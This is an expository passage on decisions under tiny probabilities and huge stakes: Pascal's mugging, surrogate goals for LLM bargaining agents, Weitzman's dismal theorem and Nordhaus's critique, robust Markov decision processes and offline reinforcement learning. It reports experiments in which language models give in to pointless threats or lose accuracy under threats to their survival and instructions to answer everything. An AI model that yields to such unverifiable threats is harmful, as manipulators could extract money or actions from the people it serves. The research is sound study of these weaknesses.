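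The prospect of imitators alone won't convince an expected-value agent with unlimited utility to refuse. If p is 10⁻²⁰ and the threat is to kill 10³⁰ people, refusing means ten billion deaths in expectation, which far outweighs losing $5,000. The argument for refusing also depends on the premise that refusing makes real threats rarer. A mugger who wants money has no reason to threaten an agent known for never paying, even if his powers are real. This reasoning doesn't apply to muggers who don't know the agent's reputation or who would carry out the threat regardless.

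If such a mugger exists, refusing harms both sides. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) studies an alternative meant to make failed threats harmless. In its example, Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements against Bob's business unless Bob's AI agent gives up a market. Bob could give his agent a surrogate goal by making it care just as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, and if the agent refuses, Bob loses nothing. This works only if Alice believes that the agent cares. The agent also gives in as often as before, so a surrogate goal reduces the damage from failed threats but doesn't stop a mugger from collecting.

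An agent that refuses threats must also distinguish them from warnings. In a threat, the speaker would have no interest in causing the harm if doing so didn't influence the agent. Someone who says that the bridge ahead has collapsed usually gains nothing from the detour, so the policy gives no reason to ignore him. But a mugger can claim that a third party will kill the people unless the agent pays for their rescue. The agent then has to judge whether the mugger is honest, which may be as hard to check as the original threat.

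### How language models respond

No published experiment seems to have tested language models on Pascal's mugging itself. A direct test would vary the size of the disaster in an uncheckable threat while holding the threat's plausibility fixed. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 come close.

Oesterheld and colleagues built 101 scenarios, such as one in which a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. Each scenario also had a pointless version, in which the threatener would spend the money on something irrelevant, such as baking pineapple pizzas. In preliminary tests, some models seemed never to give in to threats. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. The researchers suggest this is because training texts contain few pointless threats, and people in those texts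 who make odd threats usually have reason to think the victim cares. They then added instructions that made the models' choices more varied and told them to ignore pointless threats, so the main results don't show what the models would do unprompted. Much of the work used 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Threats don't reliably change how well models perform on tests. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, found that neither threatening models nor offering them tips had a meaningful effect on difficult academic benchmarks, although results on single questions could vary widely. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) tested 11 models on 291 tasks, including unanswerable questions that a model should decline. A threat to the model's survival made almost no difference when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. When the prompt told the model to answer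 everything and never claim a lack of information, eight of the 11 did much worse, even if a harmless notice replaced the threat. Adding a threat could make the drop larger. DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points with the instruction alone and by 30.2 points with a threat added.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models how much they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game. Most named a small sum, as people do. With some randomness added to the answers, 26 of the 28 gave a finite amount, and the median was $10. The researchers then cut the game off after 20 tosses, giving it an expected value of $21. The answers of 26 models now tracked the expected value, although people might be expected to pay less for a game without the largest prizes. The models' caution in the original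 game therefore doesn't show that they would be cautious about a large finite stake. A mugger's number is always finite too, but he doesn't state the probability as the game does.

An informal online test is closer to the mugging, though it proves little. A user asks a chatbot to choose a number up to 100, claims that the choice has just saved that many lives, and asks for another number. One tester reported that ChatGPT chose a negative number and that two Claude models didn't choose 100. When he described the game to Claude Opus 4.5, it answered that a model should ignore the claim, which it can't verify, and choose as usual. The tester thought that 100 was the only sensible choice, since it does no harm and might save lives. Someone else replied that a user who plays such a game is already being misleading, so the opposite of his claim might be just as likely to be true.

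## Weitzman's dismal theorem on catastrophic climate change

A small chance of an unlimited loss can dominate a decision even when nobody makes a threat. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) used ordinary statistics to derive such a result for cost-benefit analysis, in which economists compare the cost of cutting emissions with the expected benefit. He argued that if nobody can put a limit on the possible damage, no finite amount of data can limit the expected loss. He called this the *dismal theorem*.

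### From scarce data to a fat tail

The model has two periods, the present and a time about two centuries ahead. Present consumption is 1, and future consumption C is what remains after climate damage. Weitzman works with the logarithm of future consumption, Y = ln C, so Y = 0 means no change and Y = −2.3 means consumption has dropped to a tenth of its present level.

Society's utility function has *constant relative risk aversion*, which means that an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η) to a society that consumes C. With η = 2, which Weitzman considers plausible, the extra unit is worth four times as much at half of present consumption and 100 times as much at a tenth. If later rewards are not discounted, the amount of present consumption that society would give up for one more unit in the future, guaranteed whatever happens, is

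$$E[C^{-\eta}]=E[e^{-\eta Y}].$$

This price is finite if Y follows a bell curve whose spread s is known. With a mean of 0 and a spread of 0.2, it is 1.08. Weitzman's agent has to learn the spread from n past observations, starting from a prior proportional to 1/sᵏ. He chose this form because it doesn't depend on the units of measurement, and a large k makes the prior weight on large spreads as small as anyone likes. If the true spread were huge, each ordinary observation would have had a low probability, roughly proportional to 1/s. So after n observations, the weight on very large spreads falls like 1/sⁿ⁺ᵏ as s grows.

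To predict Y, the agent averages the bell curves for all these spreads. The result is a *Student-t* distribution, which looks like a bell curve in the middle but has a *fat tail*, where the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. With ten observations and k = 1, the chance of an outcome at least five estimated spreads below the mean is about 1 in 3,700, compared with 1 in 3.5 million for a bell curve with that spread.

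The price then depends on whether probability falls faster than marginal utility rises as s grows. Suppose n + k = 20. Doubling s from 50 to 100 divides its weight by about a million, but it makes marginal utility at an outcome one spread below the mean e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, times as large. The rise in marginal utility outweighs the fall in probability for any finite number of observations, so the price is infinite. Weitzman shows that this holds for almost any shape of the underlying distribution, including shapes that would rule out unlimited disaster if s were known.

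Ikefuji and co-authors point out that, under the theorem, society should postpone any unit of present consumption to lessen future catastrophes. This paralysis follows from a prior that many statisticians would call neutral.

### Where to cut the tail

Analysts usually avoid the problem by truncating the tail, which means ignoring outcomes beyond some point. The table shows the effect in a simple case with η = 2. Future consumption stays at 1 unless a disaster cuts it to a tenth, a hundredth and so on. In the fat-tailed version, the chance of a drop to 10⁻ʲ is 1% divided by j³. In the thin-tailed version, the chances fall much faster as j grows.

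| Worst outcome counted | Its chance, fat tail | Price, fat tail | Its chance, thin tail | Price, thin tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1 in 100 | 2.0 | 1 in 100 | 2.0 |
| 1/100 | 1 in 800 | 14.5 | 1 in 100,000 | 2.1 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 in 2,700 | 385 | 1 in 10 billion | 2.1 |
| 1/10,000 | 1 in 6,400 | 16,010 | 1 in 10¹⁷ | 2.1 |

An analyst using the thin tail can stop at the second row with almost no effect on the answer, but with the fat tail the answer depends on where she stops and is determined by outcomes that nobody has observed.

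Weitzman made the price finite by assuming that consumption never drops below a floor D, which he linked to the *value of a statistical life*. This is the rate at which people trade money against small risks of death. Someone who consumes $50,000 a year and wants $500 to accept an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of dying has a value of a statistical life of $5 million, or 100 times yearly consumption. Weitzman calls this multiple λ, and sets the utility of death to zero. With η = 2, the floor is then

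$$D=\frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

A λ of 100 puts the floor at about 1% of present consumption. Weitzman thought λ should be much higher for the survival of civilization, and a value of 1,000 puts the floor at about 0.1%. Society would give up a share qλ/(1 + qλ) of its consumption to remove a probability q of falling to the floor. If q is 0.5%, that share is 33% for λ = 100, 83% for λ = 1,000 and 98% for λ = 10,000.

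Weitzman didn't think that data could settle the choice of floor. Estimates of the value of a single human life vary widely, and nobody has observed a civilization trading consumption against its own risk of extinction. More observations of Y don't settle it either. They eventually bring the price to its true value if the floor is fixed, but however many there are, a low enough floor can make the price arbitrarily high. A critic can therefore always ask what would happen if the floor were lower. A prior that falls faster than any power of s would also make the price finite, but the price would then depend on the details of that prior. Weitzman defended his own device only as better than the alternatives.

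The floor matters less in some cases than Weitzman's argument suggests. With ten observations, k = 1 and an estimated spread of 0.2, lowering the floor from 1% of present consumption to a millionth raises the price by less than 1%. The price exceeds 100 only when the floor reaches a billionth, far below what anyone could live on. With an estimated spread of 1, an ordinary bad outcome cuts consumption by almost two thirds, and lowering the floor from 1% to 0.1% raises the price from about 22 to about 70. How much the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on how wide the uncertainty is apart from the extreme tail.

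### Nordhaus on the conditions

The climate economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. He developed the point in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). A fat tail alone does not make expected marginal utility infinite. If the chance that consumption drops below c shrinks like cᵃ as c approaches zero, expected marginal utility is finite whenever η is smaller than a.

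To estimate the exponent, he collected data on output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. The exponent was 4.2 for all ten-year declines of at least about 15%, and 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75, for declines of more than 70%. He concluded that with an exponent of 3 the theorem would need an η of at least 4, which is more risk aversion than people normally show. The threshold should be 3, because his formula uses the exponent of the probability density, while his estimates are for the cumulative probability. An η of 2 still gives a finite price, but the estimate of 2.4 for the worst declines is only slightly higher. These disasters also struck single countries while the rest of the world kept trading, so they are weak evidence about a worldwide collapse.

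Nordhaus puts the fat tail on consumption, while Weitzman puts it on the logarithm of consumption. With an exponent of 3, a drop to a ten-thousandth of present consumption is 1,000 times less likely than a drop to a thousandth in Nordhaus's version, but only about 2.4 times less likely in Weitzman's, where the price is infinite for any positive η. Both results are correct. Nordhaus objects that scientists need not adopt Weitzman's distribution, since they base their estimates on physics and many kinds of evidence as well as on samples.

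Nordhaus also objects to the utility function. If utility falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero, society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were 10⁻²⁰. He would make near-zero consumption extremely bad but not infinitely bad. Bounding utility like this also protects an agent from Pascal's mugger. Weitzman's floor already bounds utility in this way, so their remaining disagreement is over how bad the worst outcome is.

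### Bounding the temperature

The uncertain multiplier in Weitzman's climate example is *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. From 22 published studies, he estimated a 5% chance that it exceeds 7 °C and a 1% chance that it exceeds 10 °C. He then allowed for the greenhouse gases that warming would release from thawing soils. Without feedbacks, a doubling would warm the planet by 1.2 °C, and with a feedback of strength g the warming is 1.2/(1 − g). Adding 0.067 to g raises a sensitivity of 3 °C only to 3.6 °C, but it raises 7 °C to about 11.5 °C. With this adjustment, Weitzman estimated a 5% chance of more than 10 °C and a 1% chance of more than 20 °C, figures he called "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

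Nordhaus criticized how Weitzman had combined the studies. Weitzman averaged their upper limits, so a study with few data could raise the average as much as a study with many. In Nordhaus's example, pooling 10 observations with 10,000 gives an upper limit less than a tenth of the average of the two separate limits. Weitzman answered that the studies were more like rival models than samples from one model, so pooling them would overstate what scientists know.

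Nordhaus credits Christopher Costello and three colleagues with a rigorous proof that a finite upper limit on the uncertain parameter can remove the infinity. He proposed limiting climate sensitivity to about 12 °C per doubling of carbon dioxide, based on 400,000 years of data from an Antarctic ice core. A simple comparison of the core's temperature and carbon dioxide records gives about 10.8 °C. This can be used as an upper bound because warming also raises carbon dioxide, so the comparison should overstate climate sensitivity.

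How reassuring this is depends on the damage at 12 °C. Most climate models in 2009 divided consumption by 1 + aT², where T is the warming. Weitzman preferred to multiply it by e^(−bT²). If both formulas give a loss of 3% at 3 °C, they give losses of 33% and 39% at 12 °C, and of 58% and 74% at 20 °C. With either formula, the temperature limit keeps consumption far from zero. But both extrapolate from modest warming, and a loss of about a third looks optimistic for a planet 12 °C warmer. Weitzman argued that a limit on temperature would leave the loss of welfare practically unlimited, because nobody knows the damage at such temperatures. The limit therefore makes the worst loss finite, but its size is still a matter of judgement.

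### What an infinite price buys

John Horowitz and Andreas Lange questioned what it means for society's willingness to pay to be infinite. The infinite price in the theorem is for the first guaranteed unit of future consumption, which does not imply that society should give up everything. Suppose future consumption has a 0.5% chance of being zero and will otherwise be 1. With η = 2, the first guaranteed unit has an infinite price. But once society has stored an amount x, its future consumption cannot fall below x, so another unit is worth at most 1/x². The best choice is to store about 11% of present consumption.

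This resolves the paradox if a safe store exists. If the catastrophe would destroy the store too, saving can't help, and society would have to eliminate the risk to make the expected loss finite. Nordhaus notes that the theorem includes no policies. If no policy can prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes contribute the same loss whatever society does and need not affect its choice.

Millner (2013), in *On welfare frameworks and catastrophic climate risks*, objects that the welfare functions used in climate economics deal badly with catastrophes that change the size of the population. With η = 2 and no floor, a person's utility is −1/C, which is negative. If total welfare is the sum of everyone's utility, every death raises it, and extinction gives the highest total, zero. Weitzman's floor avoids this by adding a constant that makes life worth more than death, but the constant depends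 on λ. Millner uses ideas from population ethics to build a welfare function that gives catastrophes less influence. Such a function depends on a moral judgement, which climate data can't provide, about how much it matters that people continue to exist.

### What Weitzman conceded

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman accepted that society would not pay 100% of its output, and called Nordhaus's point that the theorem needs several conditions "essentially correct". He warned economists against a "Hamlet-like paralysis" in which they abandon cost-benefit analysis. He wrote that fat tails favoured stronger cuts in emissions, but he couldn't determine how much stronger. In Weitzman (2011), he still defended the basic ideas more firmly than the particular mathematics.

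Weitzman still held that the answer is sensitive to the cut-off after the infinity is gone. He also argued that a policymaker who finds a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed model equally credible should lean towards the fat-tailed one, as a homeowner would buy fire insurance if two experts disagreed about the need for it. But this reasoning applies at almost any level of credibility. In the table above, with outcomes counted down to 1/10,000, a weight of only 1% on the fat tail raises the price from 2.1 to about 162. Whoever proposes the fattest tail has the most influence, as in Pascal's mugging.

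Weitzman used evidence beyond the theorem to argue that climate change should be taken more seriously than other imaginable disasters. Greenhouse gas levels were already far above those of the past 800,000 years. Nordhaus suggested waiting and correcting course if the warming turned out badly. Weitzman replied that about 35% of any added carbon dioxide is still in the air after 100 years and about 20% after 1,000, so it could be too late to correct course by the time the danger was clear.

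Nordhaus distinguishes *strong tail dominance*, in which the best policy keeps changing as analysts include rarer outcomes, from *weak tail dominance*, in which rare outcomes matter greatly but the best policy eventually stops changing. Later research gives more support to the weak kind. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, reports that around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change comes from outcomes with a probability of at most 5%. Ignoring these outcomes is therefore a serious error even when the expected loss is finite. Nordhaus concluded in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies.

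Some later researchers have questioned whether to use a single prior at all. *A Satisficing Framework for Environmental Policy Under Model Uncertainty* (2021) assumes that no single prior can represent the uncertainty about climate, damage and costs, and looks for policies that are good enough instead of optimal. *Decision-making under model misspecification* compares the policies that several decision rules recommend, and replaces one source of uncertainty at a time with its central estimate to see which recommendations change. Such comparisons can show where the choice of rule matters, but they don't measure how much a society should pay to prevent the end of civilization.

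## Robust Markov decision processes and excessive caution

The policymaker in Weitzman's model makes one choice between the present and the future. Most learning agents make a long series of choices, each of which changes the situation for the next. If such an agent assumes the worst at every step, the effects of those assumptions compound, and the agent can become far more cautious than any one assumption would make it.

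The usual model of such a series is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a list of states, a list of actions, a reward r for each move between states, and a table of transition probabilities. For each state s and action a, the table gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the agent moves to state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the agent can ignore how it got there. If it knows the table, the value of a state under the best policy satisfies the *Bellman equation*:

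$$v(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\big].$$

The agent can solve this equation by guessing the values, calculating the right-hand side, and repeating with the results as its next guess. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 the error shrinks at least a hundredfold in 44 passes.

The agent has to estimate the table from data, and the best policy for the estimate may do badly if the estimate is slightly wrong. A *robust Markov decision process* therefore replaces the table with an ambiguity set of tables, usually all those within some distance of the estimate. The agent looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance across the set. Grand-Clément traces the idea to 1973 in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026). The field became active after 2005, when Garud Iyengar published methods for solving a large class of these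 problems, as did Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui.

### Choosing the worst case one state at a time

Their methods require the ambiguity set to be *rectangular*. This means that the worst probabilities for one state and action can occur together with the worst probabilities for any other, just as a point in a rectangle can combine any allowed width with any allowed height. If 𝒫(s, a) is the set of allowed probabilities for one state and action, the *robust Bellman equation* is

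$$v(s)=\max_a\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}P(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\big].$$

The minimum involves only one row of the table at a time, so the agent can solve the equation with the same repeated passes, and the error shrinks at the same rate. According to *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026), there is then always an optimal policy that picks one fixed action in each state. A weaker version of the condition separates the states but lets the probabilities for different actions in the same state depend on each other, and the best policy may then have to choose randomly between actions.

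Real uncertainties are often linked across states. Suppose a cyclist rides out and back on a windy day. She has a 0.9 chance of finishing a leg on time with the wind behind her and a 0.8 chance with the wind against her. The wind helps on one leg and hinders on the other, so her chance of finishing both on time is 0.72 whichever way it blows. A rectangular set allows the wind to be against her on both legs, which gives a worst case of 0.64.

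A set that linked the two legs would be more accurate, but the agent could no longer work out the worst case for each leg separately. Grand-Clément shows that for general sets, even finding the worst-case value of one fixed policy is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. In his proof, only one state gives a reward, and the worst table keeps the agent away from it for as long as the links between states allow. The agent stays away longest if it visits every other state exactly once before returning, so finding the worst table would also settle whether a network has a round trip that visits every point once, which is a well-known hard problem.

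Rectangularity also affects whether the agent learns. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0, and the agent then returns to the start. If the ambiguity set contains just two tables, one for each way of assigning the actions, the agent can choose at random once, see which action is good, and use it from then on. With γ = 0.9, this policy guarantees a value of 4.29, while the best policy without memory guarantees only 2.37.

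If the set also contains all the tables in between, the first action can lead to the good state with any probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. In the worst table both probabilities are one half, so there is nothing to learn and no policy can guarantee more than 2.37. An agent that chooses at random forever is now optimal. An agent that repeats an action after a success and switches after a failure has the same guarantee, but it does much better when one action is better than the other. If p is 0.9, it reaches the good state on 82% of later visits instead of 50%. The maximin rule still ranks this learning agent equal to the random one.

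### Ten uncertain steps

Suppose an agent can either stay where it is, which is worth 0.2, or take a ten-step route, which gives a reward of 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. The agent estimates that each step succeeds with probability 0.9, but its data are also consistent with any probability down to 0.8. There is no discounting.

Under the estimate, the route is worth 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, so the agent should go. With a rectangular set, the robust Bellman equation works backwards from the end. The last step is worth 0.8, the last two are worth 0.64, and the whole route is worth 0.8¹⁰, or 0.11, so the robust agent stays.

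Assuming 0.8 for any single step is reasonable. But if each step had an independent 5% chance of being at its worst, the probability that all ten were at their worst would be about 10⁻¹³. The average chance of completing the route would be 0.33, so an agent with those beliefs would take it. The ratio of the estimate to the robust value grows with distance, from 3.2 over ten steps to 10.5 over twenty, although the agent is no less certain about any single step.

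An older kind of worst-case learning is more cautious. In the 1990s, Matthias Heger proposed an algorithm that values an action by the worst result that can follow it, however improbable. Any step on the route can fail, so this algorithm would value the route at 0 even if each step succeeded 999 times in 1,000. In 2003, Chris Gaskett found learning of this kind extremely pessimistic and proposed a compromise, in which the designer chooses how much weight to give the worst next action and the rest goes to the best.

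The review *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) describes rectangular sets as overly conservative and not always suited to real problems. In one of its examples, a model of a patient's health, the same illness affects how the patient does in every state, so the worst probabilities for a mild stage and those for a severe stage may not come from the same illness.

### A limit on how much goes wrong

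*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) limits the number of states whose probabilities can differ from the estimate. The table shows the value of the ten-step route under different limits. The last column gives the probability that more steps than the limit are at their worst, if each step independently has a 5% chance of being so.

| Steps allowed at their worst | Worst-case value | Choice | Chance of exceeding the limit |
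|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | go | 40% |
| 1 | 0.31 | go | 8.6% |
| 2 | 0.28 | go | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.24 | go | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.22 | go | 1 in 16,000 |
| 5 | 0.19 | stay | 1 in 360,000 |
| 10 | 0.11 | stay | 0 |

A designer needs some idea of how the errors arise to choose the limit, even though Mannor and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method doesn't need a probability distribution over the tables. If one cause, such as rain, puts all ten steps at their worst on 5% of days, any limit below ten is exceeded on those days. With a limit of two, the worst-case value is 0.28, but the true value on a rainy day is 0.11.

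To solve the problem, the agent adds to each state a counter of how many steps have already been at their worst. Once the counter reaches the limit, the agent uses the estimate for all the remaining steps. With a limit of two, the ten-step route needs three copies of each state.

The counter can make the agent bolder after bad experiences. Halfway along the route, an agent that has met no bad steps must allow for two in the remaining five, so it values the rest of the route at 0.9³ × 0.8², or 0.47. An agent that has already met two bad steps values the same five at 0.9⁵, or 0.59. A Bayesian agent that was unsure how common bad steps are would instead become more cautious after meeting two early on, because they suggest that more will follow.

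The agent also has to know which steps were at their worst, but completing a step doesn't reveal whether the probability of completing it was 0.8 or 0.9. Grand-Clément calls this an important limitation of *k-rectangular* sets, a generalization in which what has already happened can leave at most k different sets of possibilities for the future. Some simple sets need a very large k, and nobody has a clear way to extend the idea to problems without a fixed end.

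Another approach limits the total size of the errors instead of their number. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) argues that a single small limit on the whole table is much easier to handle than the general case, and compares the problem to packing a small bag with the most valuable items. According to *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), non-rectangular sets can be less conservative, but they worsen the guarantee on the algorithm's regret.

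### Percentiles, posterior sets and regret

An agent with a posterior over tables can aim for a result that it will probably exceed, an approach that Erick Delage and Shie Mannor proposed in 2010 as *percentile optimization*. If each step has an independent 5% chance of being at its worst, there is a 91% chance that at most one step is at its worst. The route is therefore worth at least 0.31 with a probability of over 90%, and an agent that wants 90% confidence takes it.

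This works for a single route, but the general problem is NP-hard, as Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, point out. They give a substitute that an agent can calculate, which applies a *quantile* in each state separately. The 0.1-quantile of an uncertain value, for example, is the level that it falls below with a probability of 10%. To guarantee a result with a probability of 1 − α across S states, the agent uses the quantile

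$$\bar\alpha=1-(1-\alpha)^{1/S}$$

in each one. For 90% confidence over ten steps, this is about 0.01. Each step has a 5% chance of being at its worst, so its 0.01-quantile is 0.8, and the route is again worth 0.11. If the agent used the 0.1-quantile at each step instead, it would value the route at 0.35, but the route is that good only 60% of the time. Working state by state thus brings back the excessive caution of the rectangular set, or else gives a guarantee that doesn't hold.

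A designer can also build the ambiguity set from the posterior. Suppose the agent starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, and plans each step with a rate that the true rate has a 95% posterior probability of exceeding. After 90 successes in 100 attempts at each step, the planning rate is 0.84 and the route is worth 0.17, so the agent stays. After 900 successes in 1,000 attempts, the planning rate is 0.88 and the route is worth 0.29, so it goes. But an agent that stays never makes those attempts, so the data must come from elsewhere. Mannor and colleagues object that Bayesian and percentile methods need prior information about how the probabilities are distributed, which the worst-case approach was meant to avoid.

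*Minimax regret* compares each choice with the best choice under the same table. If the route is worth 0.11, the agent that goes loses 0.09 by not staying. If it is worth 0.35, the agent that stays loses 0.15 by not going. Going has the smaller worst regret, so the agent goes. Unlike maximin, the rule counts missed opportunities, so invented opportunities can change the agent's choice. If someone persuades the agent to include a table in which every step is certain to succeed, the regret of staying rises to 0.8, and the agent would take the route even if the penalty for failure were 0.7. The rule is also hard to apply to long problems because the best policy differs from table to table, so the agent can't work out the worst regret one state at a time.

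### Relaxing caution as data arrive

Song and colleagues want an agent to be cautious while it has little data and to explore later. Their agent has a posterior over the probabilities in each row of the table. It values an action at its reward plus the discounted α-quantile of the value of the next state. A low α makes the agent pessimistic about actions it has rarely tried, and an α above 0.5 makes it optimistic. This effect is roughly proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations.

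They first show why a fixed low quantile fails. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 per step. The agent can also run a test, which gives no reward on that step but reveals whether a second action gives a reward of 1 per step forever or nothing. The agent gives the good possibility a weight of 0.8. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, always choosing the safe action is worth 5. Running the test is worth 4.5 if the news is bad, because the agent then returns to the safe action, and 9 if the news is good, for an average of 8.1. An agent that judges each plan by a quantile below 0.2 compares 4.5 with 5 and never runs the test.

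The agent can therefore lose at most 0.5 by running the test, which has an expected value of 7.4. But an agent with α = 0.2 values the test at 4.5, because its quantile falls on the bad result, so it keeps choosing the safe action and learns nothing. Song and colleagues call this a "self-confirming trap", although the agent could leave it at any time, unlike a trap in the usual sense.

Their remedy is to change the quantile over time. The agent divides its experience into rounds and makes a new plan at the start of each. In round k, it evaluates action a in state s at the quantile

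$$\alpha_k(s,a)=\max\left\{1-\delta\, n_k(s,a)\,\frac{\ln(2k)}{\sqrt k},\ \alpha_{\min}\right\}.$$

Here n is the number of times the agent has taken this action in this state, divided by the average count across all state-action pairs. An action never taken in a state counts as taken once. The designer chooses δ, which controls how fast caution fades, and the floor α_min, which was 0.2 in the main experiments.

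In the first round, every action is at the floor of 0.2. In a typical experiment with 16 states, four actions and δ = 10, the agent goes through about 900 rounds in 4,500 steps. At the end, an action tried as often as the average is still at 0.2, one tried a tenth as often is at about 0.75, and one never tried is at about 0.96. The agent therefore becomes less cautious mainly about the actions it has neglected. An action it has never tried passes 0.5 after roughly 600 steps, and the agent is optimistic about it from then on.

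### How the changing quantile performed

Song and colleagues compared their agent with three agents that used fixed quantiles of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and with a version of Thompson sampling. They ran each agent 100 times. In the first environment, RiverSwim, the agent starts at the left end of a row of six or ten states. It can collect a reward of about 0.005 per step there or swim towards a much better reward at the far right.

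In the six-state version, the agent with a fixed quantile of 0.1 stayed near the start, earned about 0.005 per step and had the largest regret of the three fixed-quantile agents. The agent with a quantile of 0.5 reached the right end more often. With ten states, all three stayed near the start, and their regret grew roughly in proportion to time. The agent with the changing quantile reached the right end sooner than Thompson sampling and had lower regret in both versions.

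The second environment, a variant of FrozenLake, penalizes exploration. The agent crosses a slippery four-by-four grid to reach a goal that gives a reward of 1. If it falls into a hole, it has a 20% chance of getting out at each step, so it loses five steps on average. A shortcut leads into a hole with probability 0.7 in one version and 0.9 in the other.

All the quantile agents had lower regret than Thompson sampling, which sometimes drew a set of probabilities that made the shortcut look good. The agent with a fixed quantile of 0.3 generally did better than the less cautious one with 0.5, but the most cautious agent, with 0.1, sometimes did worse than the one with 0.3. The changing quantile also generally produced the policies with the best tenth percentile under the agent's own posterior, which is the kind of robustness it was meant to provide.

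The choice of δ mattered little in a version of FrozenLake without the shortcut, where raising it from 5 to 15 lowered total regret from 297 to 288, or about 3%. The method needs more computing time because the agent must estimate many quantiles. In a version with continuous positions, a run took 21.2 minutes, compared with 5.5 minutes for Thompson sampling.

These results cover dangers the agent can recover from. In both environments, the agent knows the rewards in advance, and a mistake only delays it. Song and colleagues prove that regret grows no faster than about the square root of the number of steps, but they measure regret from the agent's current state, so an agent in a permanent trap has none. They also distinguish their work from research on safe exploration, in which the environment is dangerous and the danger doesn't shrink as data accumulate.

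In a world with traps, the changing quantile could be reckless. At a quantile of 0.96, an agent that considers only two possibilities for an untried action, a trap and a good result, will take the action even if it gives the trap a weight of 0.9. Low quantiles have a different problem, since they ignore how bad the results below them are. Suppose an untried action has a 1% chance of being a trap that gives −999 per step and otherwise gives 1. Its expected value is −9, but its 0.2-quantile is 1, so the agent takes it, and would do the same if the trap gave minus a billion. Like a cut-off on tiny probabilities, this protects the agent from Pascal's mugger, but it also makes the agent ignore true warnings until the probability of disaster reaches 20%.

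### Catastrophes outside the set

A robust policy is guaranteed to achieve at least its worst-case value only if the true table is in the ambiguity set. Grand-Clément shows that if a designer builds the set from data by a method that captures the true table 95% of the time, the policy achieves at least that value with probability at least 95%.

Suppose the seventh step of the route crosses a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, with a loss of 1,000 if it does. The designer has listed only the ten steps, success and ordinary failure as states, so no table in the set can describe a collapse. An agent that allows for two bad steps still values the route at 0.28 and goes. It reaches the bridge about 53% of the time, so the expected loss from a collapse is about 5.3. The agent with the rectangular set stays at home and avoids the bridge, but only because it guards against ordinary failures.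 If staying were worth 0.1 instead of 0.2, it would go too.

Adding the collapse to the list of states may not help. One popular measure of risk, *conditional value at risk*, is the average of the worst results, such as the worst 20%. Grand-Clément explains that this is the same as taking the worst case over all distributions that multiply no probability by more than a fixed factor, which is five for the worst 20%. If the agent estimates a 1% chance of collapse, it plans for 5%. But if it estimates the chance from the number of collapses in its data and there have been none, both the estimate and the chance it plans for are zero. Sets based on *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a common measure of how far one distribution is from another, also keep a zero estimate at zero. The agent can plan for the worst of infinitely many tables and still give the collapse no weight, just like an expected-value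 agent that left it out of its prior.

Other measures of distance do allow unseen events. If the set contains every table that moves up to 1% of the probability in each row to other states, the worst table moves that 1% to the collapse at every step, including steps with no bridge. Since an ordinary failure can end the route early, the chance of a collapse along it is about 6.5%, and the route has a value of about −65. Staying at home may carry the same 1% risk if the designer treats every action alike.

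The designer can avoid this by allowing less probability to move in rows with more data, so that the agent does not treat well-tested actions as dangerous. Penalties in learning from fixed data rest on a similar idea. But an untried action has no data, so the set may allow all of its probability to move to the collapse. The robust agent then values the untried action at −1,000 and refuses it, even if it is only a different road to the same place.

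## Learning from fixed data with a penalty on untried actions

A designer can also make an agent cautious without an ambiguity set, by lowering the estimated value of any action that is rare in its data. This approach, called *pessimism*, is the usual one in *offline reinforcement learning*, where the agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour, such as hospital records or logs of human driving, and can't try actions itself.

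### Why rarely tried actions look too good

Suppose a record covers 101 actions. One has a true average reward of 0.5 and appears 400 times. The other 100 have a true average of 0 and appear once each. Individual rewards vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. The good action's recorded average will be close to 0.5, but the highest reward among the other 100 will typically be about 2.5. An agent that picks the action with the highest recorded average will almost certainly pick one whose true average is 0.

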